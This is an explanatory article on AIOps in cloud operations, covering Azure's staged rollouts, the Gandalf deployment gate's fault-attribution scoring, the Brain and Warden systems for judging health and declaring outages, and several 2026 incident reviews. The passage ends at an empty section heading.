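# AIOps in cloud operations: outage declarations, automated deployment gates, and checks that approve harmful changes

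## What is AIOps, and how does a cloud provider release a change?

AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) uses statistics, machine learning and, more recently, AI agents to monitor and run computer systems. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage from their own datacenters, use it to judge the health of their platforms, declare outages, and decide whether to let a new version of their software continue spreading to more machines. Microsoft adopts the research firm Gartner's definition, in which AIOps combines big data, machine learning and visualization to automate work such as correlating events, detecting anomalies and finding causes. The term is used loosely and can cover ordinary software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) lists AIOps among its keywords, but the system it describes mostly compares measurements with thresholds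 that engineers have set.

All such systems work on telemetry, the measurements that a running system emits. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) counts logs, metrics and traces as telemetry. A log is a dated record of events, often error messages. A metric is a number sampled at intervals, such as processor load or the share of requests that fail. A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it.

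Cloud operators turned to automation largely because of the volume of data. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that release decisions at Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, traditionally relied on emails, approvals from several parties and the experience of the people in charge. The paper describes the service that took over much of this work, which by then processed about 270,000 platform events a day and logged some 600 million API calls (requests from one program to another). Microsoft says Azure has more than 200 datacenters in more than 60 regions, with thousands of software components, and argues that no person could reason over all the signals. Some faults are also minor in any one cluster (a group of servers managed together) but serious across many, so an engineer watching a single cluster may not notice them. Brain, a later Microsoft system, assesses the health of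 the whole platform and declares outages.

### The route of a change through Azure

A change here means any new version of the provider's code or settings. Azure's engineers send both through the same stages because a new setting can activate a dormant defect in old code. A rollout is the release of a change in stages to more and more machines. Li and colleagues give Azure's order as stage, canary, pilot, light region, heavier region, half of the region pairs, and then the other half. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, by the Azure engineer Cristina del Amo Casado, explains most of these steps.

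Suppose an engineer changes the host operating system, the software that runs directly on Azure's physical servers and hosts customers' virtual machines. She tests the new version on her own computer and pushes it to a staging environment that the compute, networking and storage teams share. The teams run stress tests and synthetic tests (simulated activity) there until the software is stable.

The change then goes to the canary, the small first group of machines or users to receive it in production. Azure's canary is unusually large, consisting of two complete regions, each a set of datacenters in one geographic area. Microsoft runs some of its own services there alongside those of a few invited customers so that usage resembles that of an ordinary region. It also periodically injects faults and rehearses disasters there. The pilot stage is still small but has a wider mix of hardware, including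 servers with graphics processors, servers with very large memory and several generations of processor, so a defect that depends on one model of machine may first appear here. For one Azure service, Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* listed special early-update versions of East US 2 and Central US as the canary regions, and West Central US as the pilot.

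"Light" and "heavier" refer to load. In an example plan from Microsoft (2017), the change goes from the pilot to four lightly loaded Asian regions, then to four European regions with medium load, and last to four busy regions in the United States. Azure also pairs every region with a second one that holds copies of stored data. The deployment system updates one before the other, so a bad change should not affect both at once.

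Each stage has a bake time, a set period during which the change runs under observation before the next stage begins. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* recommends allowing enough time between groups to monitor the health of the workload. This takes time because load varies over the day, with office workers arriving in the morning and gamers in the evening, and because some operations, such as creating new virtual machines, happen only occasionally. At Azure, a central policy sets the bake times, and developers cannot shorten them at will. Bake times make rollouts slower. In Azure's figures from about 2018, more than a fifth of rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

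A deployment gate is a check that determines whether a rollout continues, pauses or is reversed. When Li and colleagues wrote, Azure's other protections included testing, the staged order of rollouts, and "watchdogs", which monitor a single component for a few known signs of a fault. Gandalf was the last safeguard, linking faults anywhere on the platform to rollouts in progress. If a gate stops a change, engineers or the deployment system can roll it back, returning the machines to the previous version. Rollback made up 15.2% of the remedies in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025).

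Cloud providers release changes in stages to limit the blast radius, meaning how many machines, regions or customers a fault reaches. Customers can guard against losing one region by keeping a second ready, but they have little defense when several regions fail together. Uptime Institute (2026), a datacenter research and advisory body, judges that the 2025 multi-region outages at Google Cloud and Azure probably interrupted even applications that had a second region ready.

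Microsoft can make exceptions to its gradual rollout. It can send a change to all of Azure at once if a vulnerability is critical enough, and it can speed up a fix when the existing problem is worse than the risk of causing a new one. Microsoft says these exceptions are very rare.

The effect of a bad change depends on which part of the platform receives it. The data plane runs on the servers that host customers' virtual machines, and includes the host operating system, software agents and device drivers. A bad change there can crash running virtual machines, slow them down or cut their connections. The control plane consists of the services that manage resources, such as Azure Resource Manager, through which customers create, alter and delete virtual machines. A bad change there causes API calls to fail. At the time of the 2020 paper, Gandalf monitored 19 data-plane and 4 control-plane components.

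### Why testing is not enough

A test environment differs from production in cluster size, hardware models, software library versions and user behavior. Li and colleagues found that the most common problems Gandalf caught came from these differences or from the links between services. In a compatibility fault, developers had tested an update against the latest hardware or software, but the production servers had different versions or models. In a contract fault, a component no longer behaved as its published interface specified, and other services that relied on it failed. A component can have this fault and still pass all its own tests.

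Meta tests changes on a pre-production tier with a copy of live traffic. But KL and colleagues write that the scale, the hardware mix and the load on other services are hard to reproduce, and that some defects appear only in production.

Scale makes the remaining defects harder to find. According to Azure's figures from about 2018, it ran more than 300 rollouts a day, and the number was rising. Over 70% of rollouts targeted more than one cluster, and about 45% of clusters received several deployments a day. An engineer who saw a server fail would often have had more than one recent change to suspect, as well as routine hardware faults and network timeouts.

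Newer figures come from other companies and count different things. Meta runs thousands of services, and every code and configuration change must go through its health checks before entering production. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed company where engineers submit tens of thousands of code edits a day. This number is not directly comparable with Azure's 300, because one rollout may carry many edits. All of the edits go through automated tests, review and canary deployment, but a small fraction still cause severe incidents. The company used to forbid all code changes during the holiday season, which lowered the risk but held up developers. It has since moved toward managing the risk of changes more flexibly.

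### How many outages begin with a change

Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says change is the primary cause of reliability problems on the platform, apart from small, common hardware failures. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems (reports that engineers write after an incident) from 2010 to 2017. Releases triggered 68% of the outages, with new program versions accounting for 37% and new configuration for 31%, while hardware triggered 2%.

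Ghosh and colleagues (2022) give a lower estimate, based on one large cloud service. According to *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), their study attributed 27.0% of high-severity incidents to code bugs and 12.5% to configuration bugs, or 39.5% in all. Including a separate deployment category would add 13.2 percentage points. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in classification. Google sorted its outages by the event that triggered them, whereas "code bug" describes the underlying defect, which can sit in production for months before anything exposes it. By these two counts, both several years old, between about two fifths and two thirds of serious incidents involve a change or a defect introduced by one.

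Recent evidence points the same way but is less direct. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports Uptime Institute's surveys of datacenter operators. Among 59 respondents who had suffered significant outages through outside IT providers, 54% named software or configuration error as a common cause. Configuration or change management was named by 41% of respondents asked about network outages and 51% of respondents asked about IT-system outages. Each respondent could pick up to three causes, so these percentages are not shares of outages. Power is still the leading cause of failures of the datacenter itself, at 45% of the most recent serious cases. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) attributes most cloud failures to configuration errors, though such errors do not always come from a recent change.

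A single change can cause a widespread outage. In October 2021, a routine configuration change to Meta's backbone network made all the company's services unreachable for six hours. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. A configuration change also caused the global Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025, which Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* lists among the year's main events. All three were changes to ordinary software or its settings, not to a machine-learning model.

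### Right and wrong verdicts

A small minority of changes are harmful, which affects how to interpret a gate's results. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of commits (recorded code edits) to production at Amazon's Prime Video lead to an incident report. The table applies that rate to 1,000 changes and a hypothetical gate.

| | Harmless change (950) | Harmful change (50) |
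|---|---|---|
| **Gate lets the rollout go on** | Right pass: 931 | False pass, or false negative: 10 |
| **Gate stops the rollout** | False stop, or false positive: 19 | Right stop: 40 |

Precision is the share of the gate's stops that were right:

precision = right stops ÷ (right stops + false stops) = 40 ÷ 59, or about 68%.

Recall is the share of harmful changes that the gate stopped:

recall = right stops ÷ (right stops + false passes) = 40 ÷ 50, or 80%.

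Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a gate works. This gate is correct for 971 of 1,000 changes, but a gate that approved every change would be correct for 950 and would block none of the 50 harmful ones.

A stricter gate usually gains recall and loses precision. Li and colleagues found that teams with few engineers often prefer a gate that sends only true alarms, while those in charge of critical services insist that it miss no bad change. When Azure had to patch millions of servers against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities that became public in early 2018, the engineers tuned Gandalf for very high recall and had enough staff to investigate the false alarms.

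People notice a false stop at once because a "no-go" from Gandalf halts the rollout and sends an email and a ticket to the team that owns the component. Its engineers then spend time on a fault that their change did not cause. KL and colleagues report that at Meta, each false stop also lengthens the queue of deployments behind it, and engineers who see too many either quit investigating them or ask to delete the check. These complaints make it tempting to loosen the thresholds, but if they are loosened too far, the check never fires and misses every harmful change.

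A false pass produces no ticket, and the rollout continues as it would after a correct pass. The harm may appear days later or in another team's service, when further changes have already reached the same machines. Some harmful changes cause no visible fault of their own for a long time. In 2024, He and colleagues analyzed 256 incidents from four systems and found that 37.87% of the erroneous changes had made the system less able to tolerate later faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring after a release misses this because the later fault may not occur for a long time. Recall is therefore much harder to measure than precision. Engineers can check the precision of the gate in the table by examining its 59 stops, but to check its recall they would have to find 10 harmful changes among 941 approvals. In practice, they count only the ones that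 somebody has traced back from an incident.

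## How does an AIOps system judge a cloud's health and declare an outage?

Azure uses one system, Blackout Resilient Azure Intelligence Network (Brain), to judge whether the platform is healthy. Deployment gates and the people who have to tell customers about an outage both rely on that judgment. Chen, who manages data scientists at Microsoft, reports in *Managing Cloud Health with AIOps* that Brain's first production version dates to early 2019 and that more than 100 major Azure services have joined it.

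In July 2026 Microsoft explained how Brain works and why the company built it. By then Azure had more than 500 datacenters in over 80 regions. Microsoft admitted that it still sometimes learns of a slowly worsening fault from a customer before its own systems detect it. Its engineers had plenty of dashboards and alerts, but no way to combine them quickly enough to act.

### From telemetry to a verdict

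Brain takes in three classes of data. The first is standardized service-level indicators (SLIs), such as the share of requests that succeed, which measure service as users receive it. The second combines data from monitors that teams have built for their own services with broader telemetry, such as deployment records, the volume of customer support requests, and signs that a fault in one service is affecting another. The third is data from outside parties, but Microsoft gives no examples of it.

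Brain adds this data to Azure Resource Graph, a searchable inventory of Azure's resources. Microsoft calls the result a "digital twin" of the platform's health, a model that changes as the platform does. The model has six parts, which the table illustrates with the example of a faulty rollout.

| Part of the model | What it records | Use when a rollout goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | Services, regions and the dependencies among them | Which other services the fault can reach |
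| Service catalog | What each service does, who owns it, how it should behave | Which team should respond |
| Runtime state | Current error rates, delays, traffic and resource use | Whether errors are rising, and where |
| Intent | Rollouts in progress, planned maintenance, capacity changes | Which change was under way |
| History | Past incidents, their causes and fixes, the signals that came before them | Whether this looks like a small wobble or a real fault |
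| Customer's view | Errors and delays that reach each customer | Who is suffering |

Brain can assess a whole service, a region, a deployment unit or a single customer's resource. For each, it returns a health state, a severity, an impact and the reason for its conclusion. Other systems use these outputs to declare outages, notify customers, send incidents to the right team, link related incidents and pause rollouts. Engineers also use them in diagnostic tools.

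Microsoft illustrates this with a hypothetical rollout in which one region's error rate rises as the new version spreads. Without a shared model, the team that owns the service sees its own errors increase. The team behind a service it depends on sees a different measurement change, and the deployment team sees a rollout proceeding normally. The three teams join a call to work out what is happening while the rollout reaches more regions.

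Brain's model already includes the rollout, what it changes and where it is going. Brain correlates the errors with the rollout, accounts for dependencies, compares the pattern with past incidents, and identifies which customers use the failing resources. It then issues one verdict, that the rollout is harming customers in this region and needs to pause. The deployment system pauses it, the incident system opens one incident instead of three, and the communication system drafts a notice for the affected customers. The pause lasts only as long as the verdict, so if Brain wrongly judged the region healthy again, the rollout could presumably resume.

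Microsoft says Brain reaches a verdict in seconds and draws on several parts of the model, so the verdict does not depend on one measurement crossing a threshold. Microsoft credits AI and machine learning for this but does not explain how Brain weighs conflicting evidence or what level of confidence it requires to stop a rollout.

Microsoft also left the definition of "healthy" to a later post in the series. It asked whose definition should count when two teams disagree about a service, and how to classify a platform that is getting worse but has not yet affected customers. These questions affect any measurement of Brain's accuracy, because teams that disagree about whether a service was healthy will also disagree about whether Brain was wrong. Chen lists the lack of an agreed ground truth among the system's difficulties, along with the rarity of faults (about one abnormal sample for every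 10,000 normal ones).

Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident on September 30, 2026 in which the company's checks marked restarted network gateways as healthy before they had reloaded their configuration and routes. The update therefore moved on to each gateway's redundant partner too early, and some customers lost their connections. Microsoft does not connect these checks with Brain or with machine learning.

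### What an outage declaration decides

Chen defines an incident as an interruption or loss of performance in a component, and an outage as a severe incident with widespread impact. An outage declaration is the provider's formal decision that an incident has become an outage. Brain declares an outage based on blast radius, though Microsoft does not state how many customers or regions a fault must affect.

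An outage declaration attributes the trouble to Azure, so the customer can stop searching for a fault in its own software. Customers can also set up alerts for their own resources, which arrive "even before outages are declared", according to Microsoft's *Get notified when your Azure resources become unavailable*. Such an alert may show that a virtual machine is unavailable without showing that a wider fault is to blame, and restarting the machine from inside can also trigger one.

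After an outage is declared, Microsoft notifies the affected subscriptions (customer accounts) through Azure Service Health, a section of the portal where customers manage their resources. Customers can have the notices forwarded by email, by text message or to their own software. Microsoft also publishes post-incident reviews, within 3 days for major incidents and within 14 days for smaller ones that involve several services.

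Azure was sending the automatic notices before Microsoft publicly described Brain. In *Advancing the outage experience* (2020), Kubba, who oversaw Azure's outage communications, set out the goal of notifying every affected subscription within 15 minutes of an outage. Kubba argued that people alone could not meet this goal because engineers take too long to investigate an alert and confirm that customers are affected. In the most recent quarter at that time, more than half of Azure's outage communications were automatic. For many services, the automatic notices arrived in under 10 minutes.

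Microsoft's *Communication philosophy* gives the same 15-minute goal. In a more recent account, Microsoft says Brain automates the first notice, which goes out within 10 minutes for 90% of Azure services and within 60 minutes for the rest. These percentages count services rather than outages, so they do not show how many affected customers were notified in time. The 60-minute limit is also four times the goal. In July 2026, Microsoft added that a "substantial majority" of outages integrated with Brain had led to automatic notices over the past year, but gave no number.

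A prompt notice can still go unread. Microsoft reports that only 20–30% of Azure subscriptions actively use Service Health.

### Warden, a published detection algorithm

*Fighting the Fog of War* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes one method for this kind of detection in full. The method is Warden, a machine-learning system that ran inside Azure's incident-management platform. Warden examines alerts from many services and estimates whether together they amount to an incident, which in this paper means a severe problem, often involving several teams, that people formally declare. Warden shows how such a system can work, but Brain may work differently, since Microsoft's account of Brain does not mention Warden.

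The paper opens with a real case in which a flawed configuration change in Azure's Storage service set off an alert at 3:54 a.m. The fault spread to databases that used the storage, which raised an alert at 4:00, and then at 4:25 to web applications that used the databases. Each team could see only its own part, so they took until 4:42 to recognize a shared problem and declare an incident. An incident commander, an experienced engineer who coordinates the teams, then took charge, and service returned to normal at 5:27. More than half of the time was spent working out what kind of problem it was.

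This was an extreme case, but delay was common. Across five major Azure services, declaring an incident took about a third of the time needed to restore service. About 67% of the incidents affected more than one service.

Warden begins by choosing which monitors to use, because several thousand of them produce far more alerts than there are incidents. The researchers divided past data into time windows and checked how often each monitor's alerts coincided with each kind of incident. They treated incidents that the same team had handled as one kind. The score for a monitor and a kind of incident is its weighted mutual information:

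score = Σ w(s, i) × P(s, i) × log( P(s, i) ÷ [P(s) × P(i)] )

In each window, s is 1 if the monitor raised an alert and 0 otherwise, and i is 1 if that kind of incident occurred and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all four combinations of s and i. P is the share of past windows in which a given event occurred, and w gives some combinations more weight.

Suppose a monitor fires in 50 of 1,000 windows and an incident occurs in 40. If the two were unrelated, about 2 windows would contain both. If 30 do, the fraction inside the logarithm is 15 and the monitor scores highly. Warden adds up each monitor's scores over all kinds of incident and keeps the 150 monitors with the highest totals. Using more than 150 improved recall only slightly.

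Every minute, Warden summarizes the last three hours of alerts from these monitors. It measures how many alerts there are, how severe they are and how many services raised them, and looks for bursts in a single datacenter or a short period. It also counts engineers' diagnostic posts, conference calls and messages to other teams. This activity starts only after people have noticed a problem, which limits how early it can help.

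A balanced random forest turns this summary into the probability of an incident. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. "Balanced" means training corrects for the rarity of incidents, which here appeared in about one window for every 25 without them. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, Warden reports a possible incident.

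It then has to work out whom to tell. Warden groups alerts that have often occurred together, that engineers have often linked in the past, or that come from the same cluster. To measure how much a group contributed, it replaces that group's values with values from a randomly chosen past window and records the change in probability:

importance = average of [ M(with the group's real values) − M(with the replaced values) ]

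M is the probability from the random forest. Warden repeats the calculation several hundred times, each time also replacing a random selection of the other groups, so that the result does not depend on one particular combination. This method adapts the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors. Warden then notifies the engineers responsible for the highest-scoring group.

The researchers used 18 months of data from 26 major services, which produced about 72% of Azure's incidents. They trained Warden on the earlier data and tested it on the last two months. Recall was about 58% at a precision above 90%, which engineers had told them was satisfactory. Both figures are based on overlapping three-hour windows, and a long incident spans many of them, so the share of incidents that Warden missed entirely could be higher or lower than 42%.

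Even so, Warden did better than the alternatives it was tested against. Methods that relied only on detecting an unusual number of alerts had very low recall, because most incidents do not raise the number of alerts far enough above normal.

Warden was faster than engineers in about 68% of the incidents it detected. In those cases, the median time saved was about 15% of the time needed to restore service. These figures exclude the incidents Warden missed. When Warden was slower than the engineers, it sent no notification.

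Warden was weaker at identifying which services an incident affected. Its list of affected services matched the real list exactly in 53% of detected incidents. In 78%, at least half of all the services named across the two lists appeared on both. It always found at least one affected service. An engineer who will investigate further can use a partly correct list, but a system that uses one to notify customers will miss some who are affected or needlessly alarm some who aren't.

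Warden only advised engineers, who still declared outages themselves. Microsoft now counts outage declarations among Brain's automated actions. Brain also takes in the volume of support requests, which Warden did not. Warden's researchers had noted that monitors do not cover every incident and planned to add customers' support cases.

### Late, missing and mistaken declarations

Two Azure incidents in September 2026 resemble Microsoft's hypothetical rollout. In both, a rollout contributed to a fault, but engineers were slow to stop the rollout or to connect it to the fault.

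On September 29, a deployment of an internal service began in Azure's Sweden Central region at 09:38 UTC. It cleared stored data that other requests relied on, and traffic to a shared backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Customers of Azure's AI services began to see failures at 10:03, and monitoring detected them at 10:17. At 11:21, engineers reviewed recent deployments of the Azure OpenAI Service, but the cause was the internal service's deployment. Microsoft linked that deployment to the failures at 16:30, about half an hour after service had recovered.

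The gateway failure of September 30 began when a temporary block on updates expired and many updates resumed at once. Their requests overwhelmed a control-plane service that an earlier change had already slowed down. The failure affected customers in at least 33 regions from 20:30 UTC. Monitoring detected lost connections at 20:43 and wider trouble at 20:58, but engineers did not pause the updates until 21:45, 75 minutes after customers were first affected. The pause helped only temporarily, and service recovered fully at 02:15, after engineers undid the earlier change.

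Microsoft does not name Brain in either review, so it is unclear whether Brain covered these services or what verdict it gave. But the incidents show that the coordination in Microsoft's example was not yet reliable across Azure two months after the company described it. They also show that detecting a fault is often quicker than fixing it. In February 2026, according to an earlier entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history*, automated alerting identified a failing identity service in East US six minutes after the harm to customers grew. Engineers quickly saw that the service was overloaded and added capacity, but it still could not handle the traffic half an hour later.

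A late notice leaves customers searching their own systems for a fault that is not there. But Kubba warned that if Azure sent a notice whenever it suspected a problem, customers with a fault of their own could blame the platform and stop looking. Some customers also connect notices to their own software, so a false one could automatically trigger an unnecessary move to another region.

An outage notice with the wrong scope can be a false alarm for customers who did not need it or leave affected customers without an explanation. Microsoft's *Understand where to go and what to expect during an incident* tells customers to open a support ticket if their symptoms do not match the notice, for example if it names one region and their trouble is in another. These tickets are a useful check on scope because they come from people the notice may have missed.

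### When the provider judges its own outages

Azure's customers depend on Microsoft to find the fault, decide how serious it is and say who is affected. These decisions can also cost Microsoft money and damage its reputation. Under a service-level agreement, a provider promises a certain level of availability and credits customers' bills if availability falls below it. Microsoft says that customers don't need to file a support ticket to receive these credits, and that tickets are for reporting symptoms that differ from the published impact. A customer that Microsoft wrongly counts as unaffected must therefore report the problem itself.

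This gives a provider a reason to declare outages late or narrowly, although it does not prove that Microsoft does so. Automation could reduce the problem, since a model that applies the same criteria every time leaves less room for a manager to hesitate, but the provider still chooses those criteria.

Microsoft's public status page shows only a small share of incidents. Microsoft uses it when a fault has broad impact across regions or services, when customers cannot reach the portal or Service Health, or when a fault is clearly broad but Microsoft does not yet know whom it affects. Kubba reported in 2020 that more than 95% of incidents appeared only to affected customers, because most incidents reach very few subscriptions.

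ZDNet's *Microsoft has a plan to try to improve Azure outage assistance* was less favorable that year. Its reporter recalled that the East US region had gone down for hours in March without appearing on the status page, and said private notices also make outages harder for journalists to track. This is one reporter's observation, but it shows how a serious fault in a busy region can go unreported on the public status page.

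In a more recent example, an outage of about 24 hours on November 12 and 13, 2026, cut customers of Microsoft 365, the company's office software, off from email and other services. During the outage, Hindustan Times' *Failed health check, elevated load, server restart* reported that Microsoft's service health page listed all customer services as "operational" while the company's X account described its repair attempts. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a latent defect in Windows that affected the configuration of its email gateways. The defect was in ordinary software, and nothing indicates that Brain covers Microsoft 365.

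Outside trackers offer only a partial check. In August 2026, IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Azure Down?* compared several of them on a day when users were complaining about Azure. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, showed trouble from 12:45 p.m. Eastern time. StatusGator listed a partial outage of a related product and, as of a check that morning, had logged 14 user reports about Azure in the previous 24 hours. 503Radar had shown Azure as normal, but its reading came from several hours before the complaints began.

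User complaints can reveal a problem that a provider has not announced, but they can also come from a fault in the user's own network or in another service. They also cannot show how promptly Microsoft notified affected customers, because outsiders do not see the private notices. Microsoft's reviews of the two September incidents include when monitoring detected each fault, but not when Microsoft declared an outage or sent the first notice. Publishing those two times would let customers compare Microsoft's performance with the 15-minute goal.

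### One verdict for every tool

Engineers need a shared verdict on a cloud's health because they struggle to coordinate without one. During the Microsoft 365 outage, they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats. *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, quotes Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, describing a "fog of war". Diagnostic data was scattered across internal systems, and responders struggled to keep track of one another's theories and decisions. The main incident began at 16:20 UTC, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. By 19:20, three hours later, Microsoft had established that the problem was a shortage of working servers rather than a spike in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step,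 how its major global outage happened*.

Microsoft argues that a shared model prevents this confusion because the gate, the notices and the engineers all work from the same verdict and evidence. It expects the benefit to grow as AI agents take on more of the work, since agents with separate data could reach confident but contradictory conclusions. It also argues that people can audit a single model.

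But a single error reaches every tool at once. Microsoft stresses that the systems that use Brain's verdict do not investigate independently. If Brain wrongly judges a region healthy, the gate lets the rollout continue, customers receive no notice, and Brain sends no engineer to investigate. A mistake in the topology could send the wrong team to investigate and notify the wrong customers.

Suppose a gate and a separate notification system each miss 10% of harmful rollouts. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of harmful rollouts, compared with 10% if they rely on the same verdict. In practice, separate tools often use the same telemetry and miss some of the same problems, so separating them helps less than this, but it still helps unless they always fail together.

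With any gate, a missed fault is harder to notice than a false alarm. It is even harder to notice when the same verdict also triggers notices and incident tickets, because the ones that might have exposed the gate's mistake never appear, and Microsoft may have to wait for customers to complain.

An audit has the same weakness. A single record of the evidence behind each verdict is easier to review than a dozen dashboards, and it should help engineers find out why Brain declared an outage when there was none. But to find the outages that Brain missed, auditors would need other evidence, such as a count of the faults that customers reported first. Brain already uses support volume as an input, so the individual tickets would be a more independent check than Brain's summary of them.

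Microsoft could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit of a shared verdict by requiring different levels of confidence for different actions. A brief pause in a rollout is easy to reverse, so it could be based on weaker evidence than a notice to thousands of customers. Individual teams could also keep a few monitors that can stop a rollout or call an engineer even when Brain reports no fault. This would bring back some of the contradictions Microsoft wants to remove, but a contradiction between two monitors is sometimes the only sign that one of them is wrong.

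## How does a gate trace faults to a change?

After a region is found to be unhealthy, the system still has to identify which change to stop. Several changes may have reached the same servers that day, and the cause may be none of them. Microsoft has not explained in detail how Brain links a fault to a rollout, but Li and colleagues describe enough of Gandalf's method to work through an example by hand.

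Gandalf uses performance measurements, failure signals such as crashes and failed API calls, and records of every deployment. Each deployment record includes the time, location, software version and details such as the hardware model. Fault records have nearly the same layout, with a fault type instead of a version, so Gandalf can match fault records against deployment records.

Gandalf detects unusual faults, works out which rollout most likely caused them, then judges whether the harm is wide enough to stop that rollout. Most of this is counting and fixed arithmetic. Gandalf forecasts normal fault levels from past data, but it uses labeled examples of good and bad rollouts only in the last step.

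### Finding unusual faults

Error codes are often too general to distinguish one fault from another. A request for computing resources may return HTTP 500, a generic server error, because Azure failed to allocate the resources or because a network operation failed. If Gandalf counted errors by code, a rise in one of these faults could go unnoticed among the others. Error messages are too specific, since two messages about the same fault may differ in the name of the virtual machine or the customer account.

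Gandalf replaces these names with placeholders and applies hierarchical clustering to the remaining text, merging similar messages into groups and similar groups into larger ones. Each final group is a fault signature. For example, messages that contain "Null References" join those labeled NullReferenceException, an error caused by trying to use an object that does not exist. Li and colleagues count more than 2,000 fault types in the control plane.

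Gandalf then estimates how often each signature should normally occur. A fixed limit would not work well, because customers create more virtual machines on weekdays and the number of failed requests rises with them. Nobody could set and maintain thousands of limits by hand either. Gandalf instead applies Holt-Winters forecasting to the past 30 days of data in steps of one hour. This standard method tracks the current level of a series, its trend and its regular cycle. In its additive form, the forecast is:

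expected faults in the next hour = level + trend + seasonal adjustment for that hour

After each hour, the method adjusts all three quantities toward the newest observation, so recent hours affect the forecast more than older ones. Gandalf marks a count as an anomaly if it differs from the forecast by more than 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation, or how widely the values usually scatter.

This limit is less strict when applied to thousands of signatures than to one. If the counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would push a signature past 4σ about once in 16,000 hourly checks. Across 2,000 signatures, that would produce about three false anomalies a day. Real fault counts tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true number is probably higher. Many real anomalies also come from power failures or defective hardware. An anomaly alone is therefore not enough evidence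 to stop a rollout.

Gandalf also gives each anomaly a z-score, (x − μ) ÷ σ, which is the number of standard deviations between the observed count x and the historical mean μ. Errors that customers cause can far outnumber errors in the platform, and z-scores put both on the same scale.

### Votes and vetoes

A rollout reaches different nodes (physical servers) at different times. If the change is harmful, faults should appear on nodes after it reaches them. Gandalf therefore measures how long after the change reached a node each fault occurred there, so that it can align faults from nodes that received the change hours or days apart.

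For each fault, Gandalf checks the changes deployed on the same node. It records a vote for every change deployed before the fault and a veto against every change deployed after it, since a change cannot cause an earlier fault. Gandalf then adds up each change's votes and vetoes across all nodes.

It counts votes over four windows, which cover the first hour after deployment, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and the whole period up to the latest data. These windows overlap, so a fault in the first hour counts in all four. Vetoes come from a single window of 72 hours. The temporal score combines them:

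temporal score = Σ wᵢ × log( (Pᵢ − B + 1) ÷ (B + 1) )

Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i, and B is the number of vetoes. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, from the shortest window to the longest, because a fault that closely follows a deployment is more likely to result from it. Li and colleagues chose the weights from experience because they had no labeled cases to calculate them from.

Vetoes reduce the influence of ambient faults, which are background faults unrelated to the change. In one Azure case, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters both before and after an update to the host operating system. The cause was defective firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. An engineer who counted only the later faults might have blamed the update.

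The formula subtracts the vetoes from the votes and divides the result by the vetoes, so a window raises the score only if it has more than twice as many votes as vetoes. Li and colleagues define the formula only for windows with more votes than vetoes, so Gandalf presumably ignores the rest.

Suppose an ambient fault occurs once an hour, both before and after a deployment. The 72 hours before the deployment produce 72 vetoes, and the 72 hours after it produce 72 votes. The change correctly gains nothing from the first three windows. But by the same arithmetic, a change that doubled the fault's rate would also gain nothing from them, since it would have 144 votes against 72 vetoes.

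### A worked example

Suppose 52 nodes show the same unusual fault, and two recent changes, X and Y, could have caused it. Change X has 3 vetoes and change Y has 1. The table shows their temporal scores, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Time since deployment | Weight | Votes for X | X's score | Votes for Y | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 8 | 40 | 8 × ln(38 ÷ 4) = 18.0 | 2 | 8 × ln(2 ÷ 2) = 0 |
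| Up to 24 hours | 4 | 50 | 4 × ln(48 ÷ 4) = 9.9 | 10 | 4 × ln(10 ÷ 2) = 6.4 |
| Up to 72 hours | 2 | 52 | 2 × ln(50 ÷ 4) = 5.1 | 45 | 2 × ln(45 ÷ 2) = 6.2 |
| Whole period | 1 | 52 | 1 × ln(50 ÷ 4) = 2.5 | 52 | 1 × ln(52 ÷ 2) = 3.3 |
| **Temporal score** | | | **35.5** | | **15.9** |

Both changes end with 52 votes, but X scores more than twice as high despite having more vetoes. Most of the faults came within an hour of X reaching the node, but one to three days after Y did. If all four windows had equal weight, with the total still 15, X's lead would be much smaller, at 36.7 to 29.9.

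Gandalf then checks where the faults occurred:

spatial score = faulty nodes that received the change ÷ all faulty nodes

X had reached 47 of the 52 faulty nodes, so its spatial score is 0.90. (X has 52 votes from 47 nodes because some nodes failed more than once.) Gandalf rules out any change whose spatial score is below a set threshold, which was 0.8 in Li and colleagues' tests to allow for errors in the telemetry. X is above this threshold and has the highest temporal score, so Gandalf attributes the fault to X.

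In describing the algorithm, Li and colleagues mention thresholds of 90% and 99% for different levels of sensitivity. Here, X would pass at 90%, but at 99% Gandalf would drop it because of five nodes that may have failed for some other reason.

The spatial score rules out changes that happened to be going out at the same time. If a third change had reached only 30 of the 52 faulty nodes, it could not explain the other 22, and Gandalf would drop it even if its timing fit well. But the score doesn't count nodes that received a change and stayed healthy, so a change that had already reached almost every node would score near 1 for any fault, and Gandalf could rule it out only by its timing.

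### Old changes and repeated faults

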